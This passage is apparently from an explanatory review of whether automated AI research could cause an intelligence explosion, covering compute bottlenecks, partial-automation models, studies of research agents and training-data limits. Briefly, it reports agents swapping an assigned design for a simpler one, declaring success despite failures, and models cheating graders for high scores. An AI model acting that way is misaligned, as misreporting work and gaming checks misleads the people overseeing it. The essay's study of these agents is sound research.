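
C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because capability has reached its ceiling of T². If the laboratory then doubles its training compute, capability quadruples, because there is twice as much compute and each unit can be put to better use.

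This could make added compute look like new discoveries. Anyone who assumes C = A · T will estimate A by dividing capability by compute. In the alternative model this gives min(A, T), which rises with compute whenever A is larger than T. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar problem in their own measure. Efficiency appeared to grow by 63% a year when they compared a series of ever larger Transformers with LSTMs, but not at all when they compared the same series with simpler Transformers.

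In a software intelligence explosion, T stays fixed. Once A passes T, further improvements in training no longer make AI researchers more capable, so that part of the feedback loop stops. The laboratory might still find more efficient ways to run its models, which would give it more AI researchers. But once research effort stops rising, progress slows because ideas get harder to find.

The real limit is probably less severe, since efficiency also improved at fixed small scales. In the first version's figures, it doubled about every 13 months at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and about every 7 months at the frontier. The slower rate would roughly halve r, the measure of returns to research. Davidson and Houlden had already cut r from 3 to 1.7 because there would be no larger machines to explore, so their estimate may already include much of this effect. If we replace that cut with a halving, their final value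 falls from 1.2 to about 1.1, and progress still accelerates slightly. The revised figures for 10¹⁶ FLOPs imply a larger cut, which lowers the final value to about 0.8, and progress slows. Neither calculation is reliable for models trained with a hundred million times as much compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than they would have, and couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Economists call this kind of response to incentives directed technical change.

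The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for this. Contestants cut the training time of one small model about 20-fold in roughly a year. But they tuned everything to a single target, and part of the gain came from making better use of particular chips, so the result is weak evidence of how fast AI in general could improve with fixed compute.

DeepSeek's experience is harder to interpret. US export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on better chips to train a Llama model that Sanderson and colleagues consider comparable or worse. But Josephson classes DeepSeek's most effective improvements as compute-dependent. The chip shortage seems to have encouraged efficiency, but not led DeepSeek to focus its research on small runs.

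Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction. Each increase in scale may make new kinds of improvement worth finding, so an explosion that began after compute had grown much further could start with many undiscovered improvements within reach. In the appendix's model, the outcome depends on how far A is below T when compute stops growing, and nobody has measured that gap.

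### Fewer near-frontier experiments

Davidson pointed out in his note for Forethought that AI progress continued over the past ten years while the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 60. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the bottleneck, in which progress is proportional to the number of such experiments.

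But it isn't clear that discoveries kept up their pace. Davidson relies on measured efficiency. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the efficiency gains from the Transformer grew with compute, so measured efficiency would have kept rising even if researchers had discovered less.

Staff numbers at the leading laboratories also grew, by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025. The extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments, which would suggest that labour can replace experiments to some extent. Alternatively, researchers may have been the scarce input all along, in which case steady past progress is compatible with a σ of zero. Suppose a field could run 1,000 near-frontier experiments a year but had only enough researchers to design 50 good ones. Cutting the number it could run to 100 would make no difference, but if AI systems could then design 10,000, the field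 would immediately run into the limit of 100.

Total compute also grew, so laboratories could run more experiments of any given size, even though they could run fewer near the frontier. If testing an idea takes, say, 10²¹ FLOPs, the number of ideas they could test rose throughout the decade. With a fixed stock of chips, that number would grow only if researchers learned to get the same information from smaller runs.

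## Whether the tasks that still need people set the pace

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI systems can already do all the thinking in AI research. Until they can, people will do part of it and could delay the rest, even if chips were plentiful. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could explode during this period with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips.

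The Jones model measures all researchers in a single unit. If the model were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't do, however many copies a laboratory runs.

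### The ceiling on partly automated research

Capability (α) is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency determines how much AI labour a laboratory has, which Tadepalli measures as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. The tasks are complements, so σ is below 1. Here σ describes how far extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, whereas Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the σ between research compute and labour.

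Suppose that AI labour is unlimited, so that the automated tasks drop out of the CES sum. The human researchers, L in number, all move to the remaining tasks, which are a share 1 − α of the total, so each of these tasks gets L/(1 − α). The sum is then (1 − α) · [L/(1 − α)]^ρ. Raising it to the power 1/ρ gives the most research that the laboratory can do:

ceiling = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is 10 times what the human researchers could do alone. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a machine does nine tenths of a job instantly, the last tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole job gets done ten times faster. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times the human level, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others. Benjamin Jones's figures for research with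 infinitely good machines follow the same formula, with σ = 0.5.

A real laboratory has limited AI labour. The next table, calculated from Tadepalli's full formula with σ at 0.61, shows how much research such a laboratory does compared with what its human staff would do alone.

| AI labour, in multiples of the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
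| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 960 |
| Without limit | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour barely helps, because people are the bottleneck on the other half. But when AI labour is only 10 times the human staff, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% doesn't help either, because it spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Human and AI labour together still equal 11 times the human staff, and research can't go faster than that total allows.

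### Two conditions for an explosion

In Tadepalli's model, A stands for the general level of AI technology, a broader quantity than the training efficiency it has meant so far. When A rises by 1%, AI labour grows by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu). By the formula above, the ceiling rises by μ/(1 − σ)%. Research effort can't outgrow AI labour for long, and it can't exceed the ceiling at all, so it ends up growing at the slower of the two rates. The research equation then gives two conditions for an explosion:

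λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

AI labour has to grow fast enough and the human share of tasks has to shrink fast enough, because a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. If AI labour grows too slowly, the laboratory can't keep up as ideas get harder to find, however many tasks AI can do. If the human share shrinks too slowly, the tasks that still need people eventually set the pace, as in Baumol's cost disease.

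An explosion therefore doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over the last tasks, but progress can still explode if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough. If that share stopped shrinking at 3%, progress would eventually slow, because the ceiling would stop rising at 33 times the human level if σ is 0, or at about 8,000 times if σ is 0.61.

### Estimating the two returns

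Nobody can measure λ, η, μ and β separately, but if past progress was steady, λη/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli calls this ratio the efficiency returns, and an explosion requires it to exceed 1. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The growth rates are the logarithms of these figures, 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07. He calculates the capability returns in a similar way, from the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks.

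To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, he drew them at random 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the draws.

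The efficiency estimate is shaky. Half its weight comes from a study of how fast the price of matching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen for openly available models. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, that study implies that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year. The other half comes from three estimates of training efficiency, although the model's input should be the efficiency of running AI systems. One of the three is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that improvements that help at every scale raised training efficiency only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year.

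The efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using the price study alone and 0.1 using the 9% figure alone. Dropping the 9% figure from the average raises them to about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together would.

He also points out that his model uses compute only to run AI researchers, so a shortage of experiments or training compute cannot slow progress. This is a large omission, since the evidence on σ and on scale suggests that both could matter a great deal. His range for the growth of research effort partly corrects for it. If we count compute for experiments as an input, research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. Tadepalli treats this as the extreme case, but it seems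 at least as reasonable as his central one for a forecast in which the stock of chips stays fixed, because laboratories made their past gains while running more experiments every year.

### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long software and research tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds on half its attempts. This length, called the time horizon, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more training compute.

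To turn the horizon into a share of tasks, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. He then fits a curve to how working hours divide between short and long tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

Tadepalli fits the curve to only 15 tasks. METR has measured human times for 96 of the tasks he uses, but he fits the curve only to those longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If he had included all those longer than one hour, each doubling would take over only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.4. Lowering σ from 0.61 to 0 has almost the same effect. With both changes, the returns fall to about 0.5, and the tasks that still need people replace efficiency as the obstacle. Few of the simulated draws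 combine two such low values, but the evidence doesn't rule them out.

Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the working hours in Tadepalli's sample. If we extend his curve to 16 hours, tasks longer than that make up about 12%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. By this reading, AI could already do nearly nine tenths of AI research.

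Tadepalli uses only the horizon's growth, so his results don't depend on that level. But the level looks far too high, which casts doubt on the method. A system that fails half the time at a given length hasn't taken over tasks of that length. METR's tasks also have a clear scope, are scored automatically and need little outside context, unlike much real research. And length is a poor guide to difficulty when the hard part is judgement. An experienced researcher may need only minutes to see that a dataset is unsuitable for the question, while an AI system might spend days running experiments on it.

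### Growth spurts

Partial automation could also cause a growth spurt. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, an AI system depends on two algorithms, and AI helps researchers to improve only one of them. If the compute costs of the two add up, overall efficiency follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. Say that each costs one unit of compute at first. If AI makes the second algorithm ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if the second algorithm became free, the first would still cost one unit, so efficiency could at most double.

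The feedback weakens well before that limit. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second algorithm raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%. Progress may speed up at first, but it slows again unless AI also begins to improve the other algorithm, which could lead to a new spurt. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

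Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check the results cheaply, such as in making a trained model run faster. It may help less with new model designs, which take expensive training runs to test. The results that Anthropic and OpenAI published with two of their 2026 models only partly fit this pattern. The models generally did better at optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours, but they often failed at complex debugging, a weakness that expensive testing would not explain.

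If a laboratory's progress sped up for a few months, an outsider could not easily tell whether the speedup was temporary or the start of an intelligence explosion. It would help to know which parts of the work AI was improving and what share of the total cost they made up.

### What research agents get wrong

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). It hopes to have an automated researcher, which would set its own research questions, by March 2028.

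eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Tadepalli's method would class tasks of this length as automated because they are well within the best models' time horizon, but many of them still take some human time.

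This is weak evidence about research taste, because someone may step in to supply a missing file or to abandon the whole plan. Anthropic uses the term "research taste" for the judgement to pick important problems, tell reliable results from unreliable ones and recognise when a line of work is going nowhere. High-level planning is a small part of what OpenAI's agents do, but that may reflect how its researchers use them more than what they can do.

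Attempts to hand over whole projects are more informative. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents write a machine learning paper from start to finish. They used models from 2025, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planning the work and Anthropic's Claude writing most of the code. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper good enough for Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

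Many of the failures were in carrying out the plan. In one project, the agents had to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a method for planning ahead in it. When training hit time limits after 1% of the steps, the coding agent replaced the design with a simpler, more familiar one that no longer tested the project's idea. Agents also lost track of earlier decisions and declared success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra list weak scientific taste as a separate problem, but with so many errors in execution, it's hard to say how much taste mattered.

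Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, come closer to isolating it. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, and credits for renting chips. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would review a conference submission.

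The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and produced complete papers with little human help. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents had trouble deciding what the evidence showed. One agent planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five. The other had to find a way to detect when a model's input data had changed in character. It tried six approaches on limited data, rejected them all within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

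The agents sought more feedback by asking other AI systems to review their drafts, but it didn't help. These reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent all its money in just over two days, partly on many small tests of different hypotheses. It found more realistic data than Claude had, but produced no new contribution.

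Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the team had argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had six days for questions that the original authors had worked on for months. But a lack of time or compute seems unlikely to explain Claude's failures, because the agents left so much of their budget unused.

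The two studies suggest that execution has improved faster than judgement. The agents in Trehan and Chopra's projects often failed to build what they had planned, while those in Kirgis and colleagues' tests built nearly everything but chose badly what to build. The comparison is loose because the projects and supporting software differed. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on this kind of open-ended research.

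### Research taste

Anthropic has tried to measure taste more directly. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in which the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The judge preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, it preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time.

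Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better taste than they do. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment and both rates applied to Mythos Preview, the model's choices would be better on average only if researchers went wrong more than two thirds of the time.

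The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the models faced the same moments. It suggests judgement about the next step is improving. A model could also be useful without being better on average, if researchers can recognise its good suggestions when they are about to make a mistake. But the test covers only single steps in problems people had already chosen. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made many sensible small corrections but never rethought the project as a whole.

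Agents do much better when somebody gives them a score to improve. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model under the supervision of a weaker one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to the larger models Anthropic uses in its products.

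Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a lot even without good taste. It says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If people do only that part, and it is 5% of the work, Amdahl's law implies that research could become at most 20 times as fast. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 would raise the limit to about 2,000 times.

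For research taste, a value of σ close to 0 seems more plausible. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments, but these could not make up for a poor choice of data. With enough compute, agents might compensate for poor taste by testing every promising direction instead of choosing among them, but this would use up experiments, which may be the scarcest input. People also still review code, and Anthropic reports that this review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code.

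If AI systems developed better taste than any person, they could get more out of each experiment as well as remove the human bottleneck. Tadepalli's model counts this only as a gain in efficiency, so it may understate the effect. It is not yet known whether laboratories can train such taste. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could provide the reward for training better agents. The AI reviewers in their tests objected to both papers they were given, but both were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

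Models may also have little material from which to learn taste. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found that GPT-5 Pro was often too confident in existing methods. This didn't surprise them, because published mathematics rarely explains why an obvious strategy fails. Machine learning papers probably leave out the same explanations. AI laboratories could supply some of them from their own records of failed experiments, if those records show why researchers gave up as well as what they tried.

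## Whether data limits self-improvement

Good examples are scarce for other abilities besides research taste. If AI systems can't produce the data their successors need, progress could stall even with plenty of chips and researchers. The research equation doesn't include this limit because it has no term for data.

### Where training data comes from

Developers use four main kinds of data. The first is text, most of it from the web. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of this text. The second is demonstrations by people, such as a doctor's worked answer, and people's judgements of which answer is better. The third is tasks with automatic graders. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts these tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The fourth is records of real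 use, such as call transcripts or customers' corrections to an AI system's work.

| Kind of data | What AI systems can produce | What still needs people, time or the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Text for pretraining | Filters for poor text, rewritten or invented text | New facts and observations |
| Demonstrations and judgements | Worked answers, ratings against written criteria | Skills that AI lacks, people's own preferences |
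| Tasks with checkable answers | Problems, tests, simulated websites | Standards for open-ended work, searches for loopholes |
| Records of real use | Simulated customers | What real customers do, results that take months to appear |

AI systems can produce good data most easily where a computer can check the answers. For example, a model can attempt a hard programming problem hundreds of times, and the developer can train the next model on the few attempts that pass the tests. Without a reliable check, the developer can't pick out the good attempts automatically, and the next model may learn its predecessor's mistakes.

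### How much algorithmic progress is better data

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of this remainder comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better test results. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resembled the tests.

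He admits he offers little detailed evidence. His explanation also implies that some of the measured progress is only better performance on tests, which may not make a model a better researcher.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reaches a similar view from the size of the gains. His best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, though he thinks anything from 2-fold to 50-fold is plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress implies about a millionfold gain between them. Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain a gain that large. He attributes most of it to data, and part to improvements that help mainly at large scale.

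Some of these gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and Ho notes that distillation doesn't improve the best models. It could give a laboratory more AI researchers without making them smarter.

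Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such a test for 2019 to 2025. The experimenters combined a published model recipe from each year with a public collection of text from each year, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because a model's prediction error isn't comparable across different training texts. Newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and newer models improved it 3.7-fold.

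The two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but changing both data and models at once raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Newer data therefore improves efficiency 12-fold with the old model recipe but only about 4-fold with the new one. Newer models improve it 3.7-fold with the old data and about 1.25-fold with the new. Data contributes more whichever is changed first, but the overlap makes the two contributions harder to separate than comparing 12 with 3.7 suggests.

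This result and Gundlach and colleagues' could both be right, despite the apparent conflict, because the two experiments measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues credited most of the gain to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute, but they measured how well models predict a fixed set of text. As one forum commenter pointed out, better data is likely to help more with practical tasks than with that measure.

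### If filtering is a one-time gain

Most of the text collections in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* are selected from the same web archive. That archive is finite, so better selection can't keep improving the data forever by removing poor text. Cunningham and colleagues also think filtering pretraining data is probably a one-time boost.

Past progress would then overstate what a laboratory could achieve later. On the figures above, data accounts for between half and nine tenths of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the data gains ended and nothing replaced them, r, the measure of returns to research, would fall by the same proportion. Even halving an r of 1.5 would bring it down to 0.75, and progress would slow down.

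That calculation is probably too pessimistic for the largest models. Kimi K2's training run used about 300,000 times as much compute as the biggest run in the experiment. Strict filtering can even hurt runs that large, partly because developers have to repeat the remaining text many times. So filtering may have contributed less to the largest models, and its end would slow their progress less. According to the post, better designs also made very large runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

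Ryan Greenblatt suggested to the experimenters that AI researchers could speed up the work on data, since much of it consists of training models on different texts and comparing the results. But if the stock of text is fixed, filtering it faster also exhausts the gains sooner, so AI progress would speed up only temporarily.

A common counter-argument is that algorithms can make the same data go further. Researchers often describe a language model's error with a formula of this kind:

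error = floor + a/N^p + b/D^q

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, p and q are positive constants. If D is fixed, the error can't fall below floor + b/D^q, however large the model becomes. An algorithm that learns twice as much from each token has the same effect as doubling D, so it lowers that limit. Economists call such an improvement data-augmenting.

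Cunningham and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that most algorithmic progress has been data-augmenting, which implies that data won't become a bottleneck. Ho now calls this result weak evidence. The margins of error were very wide, and small changes to the fitting method sometimes reversed it. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that most innovations in image recognition saved compute rather than data.

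A deeper problem with using the language-model result to dismiss data limits is that the statistical model behind it doesn't measure data quality. It therefore can't distinguish a better algorithm from better text, since either one makes each token more useful. Ho notes that the result fits Millidge's explanation too. A stronger reason to doubt a data limit is that AI systems may be able to make the data themselves.

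### Building tasks for reinforcement learning

Progress increasingly depends on data used after pretraining. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Cunningham and colleagues think post-training data may be easier to expand than web text, and that AI systems could help design it.

Much of the data comes from environments, the settings in which models attempt tasks. An environment might be a working copy of Airbnb's website, with a task such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city and a grader that checks the answer. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Most quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases at $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complex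 product such as Slack can cost $300,000.

Laboratories also need a steady supply of harder tasks as models improve. A model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a task that it always solves or never solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

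Laboratories still spend much less on environments than on compute. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, whereas Barber and Denain put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $19 billion for 2026. This comparison understates how much laboratories depend on data, because public text has cost them very little.

One of the strongest claims about a data shortage comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025). In *How to fully automate software engineering*, they argue that models trained by reinforcement learning perform poorly on unfamiliar tasks mainly because their training environments are too crude and too few. They compare this to training GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, which they say would have failed even with enough compute. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI laboratories, so it has a financial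 interest in this claim.

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) argues that data and compute are complements. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15. One training run then spends $480 on that task, and five runs spend $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task itself would make little sense if a poor task wasted that compute. The $15 is what customers paid for xAI's Grok 4, so a laboratory with spare chips would pay less, but the argument still holds at half that price.

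The number of tasks needed may be a bigger obstacle than the price of each one. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), the same team notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of non-stop work. They estimate that laboratories would need tasks representing about 10,000 years of such work to use as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the largest pretraining runs. If each task took a person eight hours, that would be about 11 million tasks. At $2,000 each, they would cost $22 billion, more than OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026.

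Mechanize's founders therefore look for training tasks that can be built partly from existing work. In what they call replication training, a model gets a detailed description of an existing program and has to write its own version. The grader checks whether the two programs behave identically. The web has plenty of software to copy, though writing good tests still takes a lot of engineering. The founders doubt that this training alone would teach models to manage projects or make plans outside software.

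AI systems already help build training tasks. Mechanize says that its engineers spend most of their time prompting coding agents, and that AI partly automates task creation. Quality control may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about models that earn high scores by cheating, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the code. If an AI system builds a faulty grader and doesn't notice, it trains its successor to exploit the fault.

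Ho suggests that better environments might be enough for a software intelligence explosion, though he doesn't know how likely that is. A reader of his Epoch AI post replied that labs will have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments before AI can do all AI research, so the easy gains may be gone by then.

Millidge draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same spending. If developers have to pay experts to cover every skill in turn, he argues, their models still lack whatever lets people learn new things efficiently. He expects this approach to be slow and expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. Erdil and colleagues expect varied environments to produce that general learning ability, much as varied text did in pretraining. So they disagree with Millidge about how much training on some tasks helps with others. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that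 mathematics tasks transfer rather poorly.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Poor transfer might not stop AI from improving itself. AI research produces code and models, and computers can test the code and measure the models' error. A laboratory can therefore generate much of the data for this work on its own chips, which it can't do for nursing or negotiating a contract.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into algorithmic efficiency, A, so whether A accelerates doesn't depend on the broad ones. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each 1% improvement in A and whether that gain shrinks as A rises.

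Suppose AI does all the research, λ − β is 0.2, so that the growth rate of A rises in proportion to A^0.2, and the broad gain from each 1% improvement shrinks in proportion to A^(−0.3) because models run short of data from other fields. By the time A has risen a thousandfold, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start, but each 1% improvement adds only an eighth as much to broad capabilities, so these are growing at half their original rate. A laboratory's own research could speed up while its customers noticed a slowdown, which would also hold back the revenue that pays for more data.

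Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely of the two in the near term. They expect it to help with software, games and mathematics, but less in messier fields. They accept that the two-way split is a strong simplification, and some abilities clearly belong on both sides. For instance, an AI system that is better at judging ambiguous evidence would be more useful in both hospitals and laboratories.

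### When work produces the data

Some data becomes available only as people and machines do the work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing each task generates data that makes machines better at it, so workers in effect train the machines that replace them.

The main question in the model is whether tasks with little data catch up. Suppose that doubling a task's data makes machines 2^h times as productive at it. The task becomes cheaper, so the economy does 2^(σh) times as much of it, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. New data arrives faster by the same factor. Take two automated tasks, the first with 16 times as much data as the second. If σh is 0.6, the first produces only about 5 times as much new data as the second, so the second gradually catches up, and machines eventually take over almost everything. If σh is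 1.2, the first produces 28 times as much, so the gap keeps widening, and people may keep some tasks permanently.

If tasks are complements (σ < 1) and data has diminishing returns (h < 1), the tasks with less data catch up, but slowly. Farboodi and colleagues show that with a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/time, for example, it would reach a tenth of its first-year level in year 10 and a hundredth in year 100. When the economy can also accumulate machines, growth in the model eventually explodes.

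Data from one task can help with others, and these spillovers change the result. If a chain of spillovers links every task to every other, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, whatever the values of σ and h. Automation can still be very uneven in the short run. In one version of the model, a core of closely related tasks produces data that mostly benefits the core. Machines take over those tasks quickly, while people go on doing most of the other work for a long time. AI research and software could be such a core.

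The model is theoretical, and it ties the supply of data to how much of each task the economy performs. Laboratories can get data faster by buying demonstrations or simulating an office. Farboodi and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI expects AI systems to learn from recordings of professionals at work. But a simulation can't supply facts that nobody has observed yet, and some results take a long time to appear. A company that wants to learn which five-year investments pay off has to wait for many of them to finish.

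The most powerful spillover may come from AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise benchmark scores, could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after its release. A system using that algorithm would need far less data from each new field, and it could collect that data while working in the field. Faster progress in narrow capabilities would then quickly lead to progress in broad ones. People already learn this way, so it is possible, but nobody knows whether today's methods of improving algorithms would find such an algorithm.

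## How many AI researchers can usefully work at once

A factory that doubles its machines and workers can at least make twice as many of the same product, but a laboratory gains nothing from discovering the same algorithm twice. Doubling the researchers therefore doubles the discoveries only if the researchers can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that models of an intelligence explosion have left this condition out.

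### A ceiling on useful effort

The research equation already allows for some duplication through λ, which Whitfill and Wu call a potential parallelization penalty. But λ stays the same however much effort a laboratory adds. Even if λ is only 0.5, a million times the effort makes progress 1,000 times as fast, so in this equation a laboratory with enough researchers could reach any pace.

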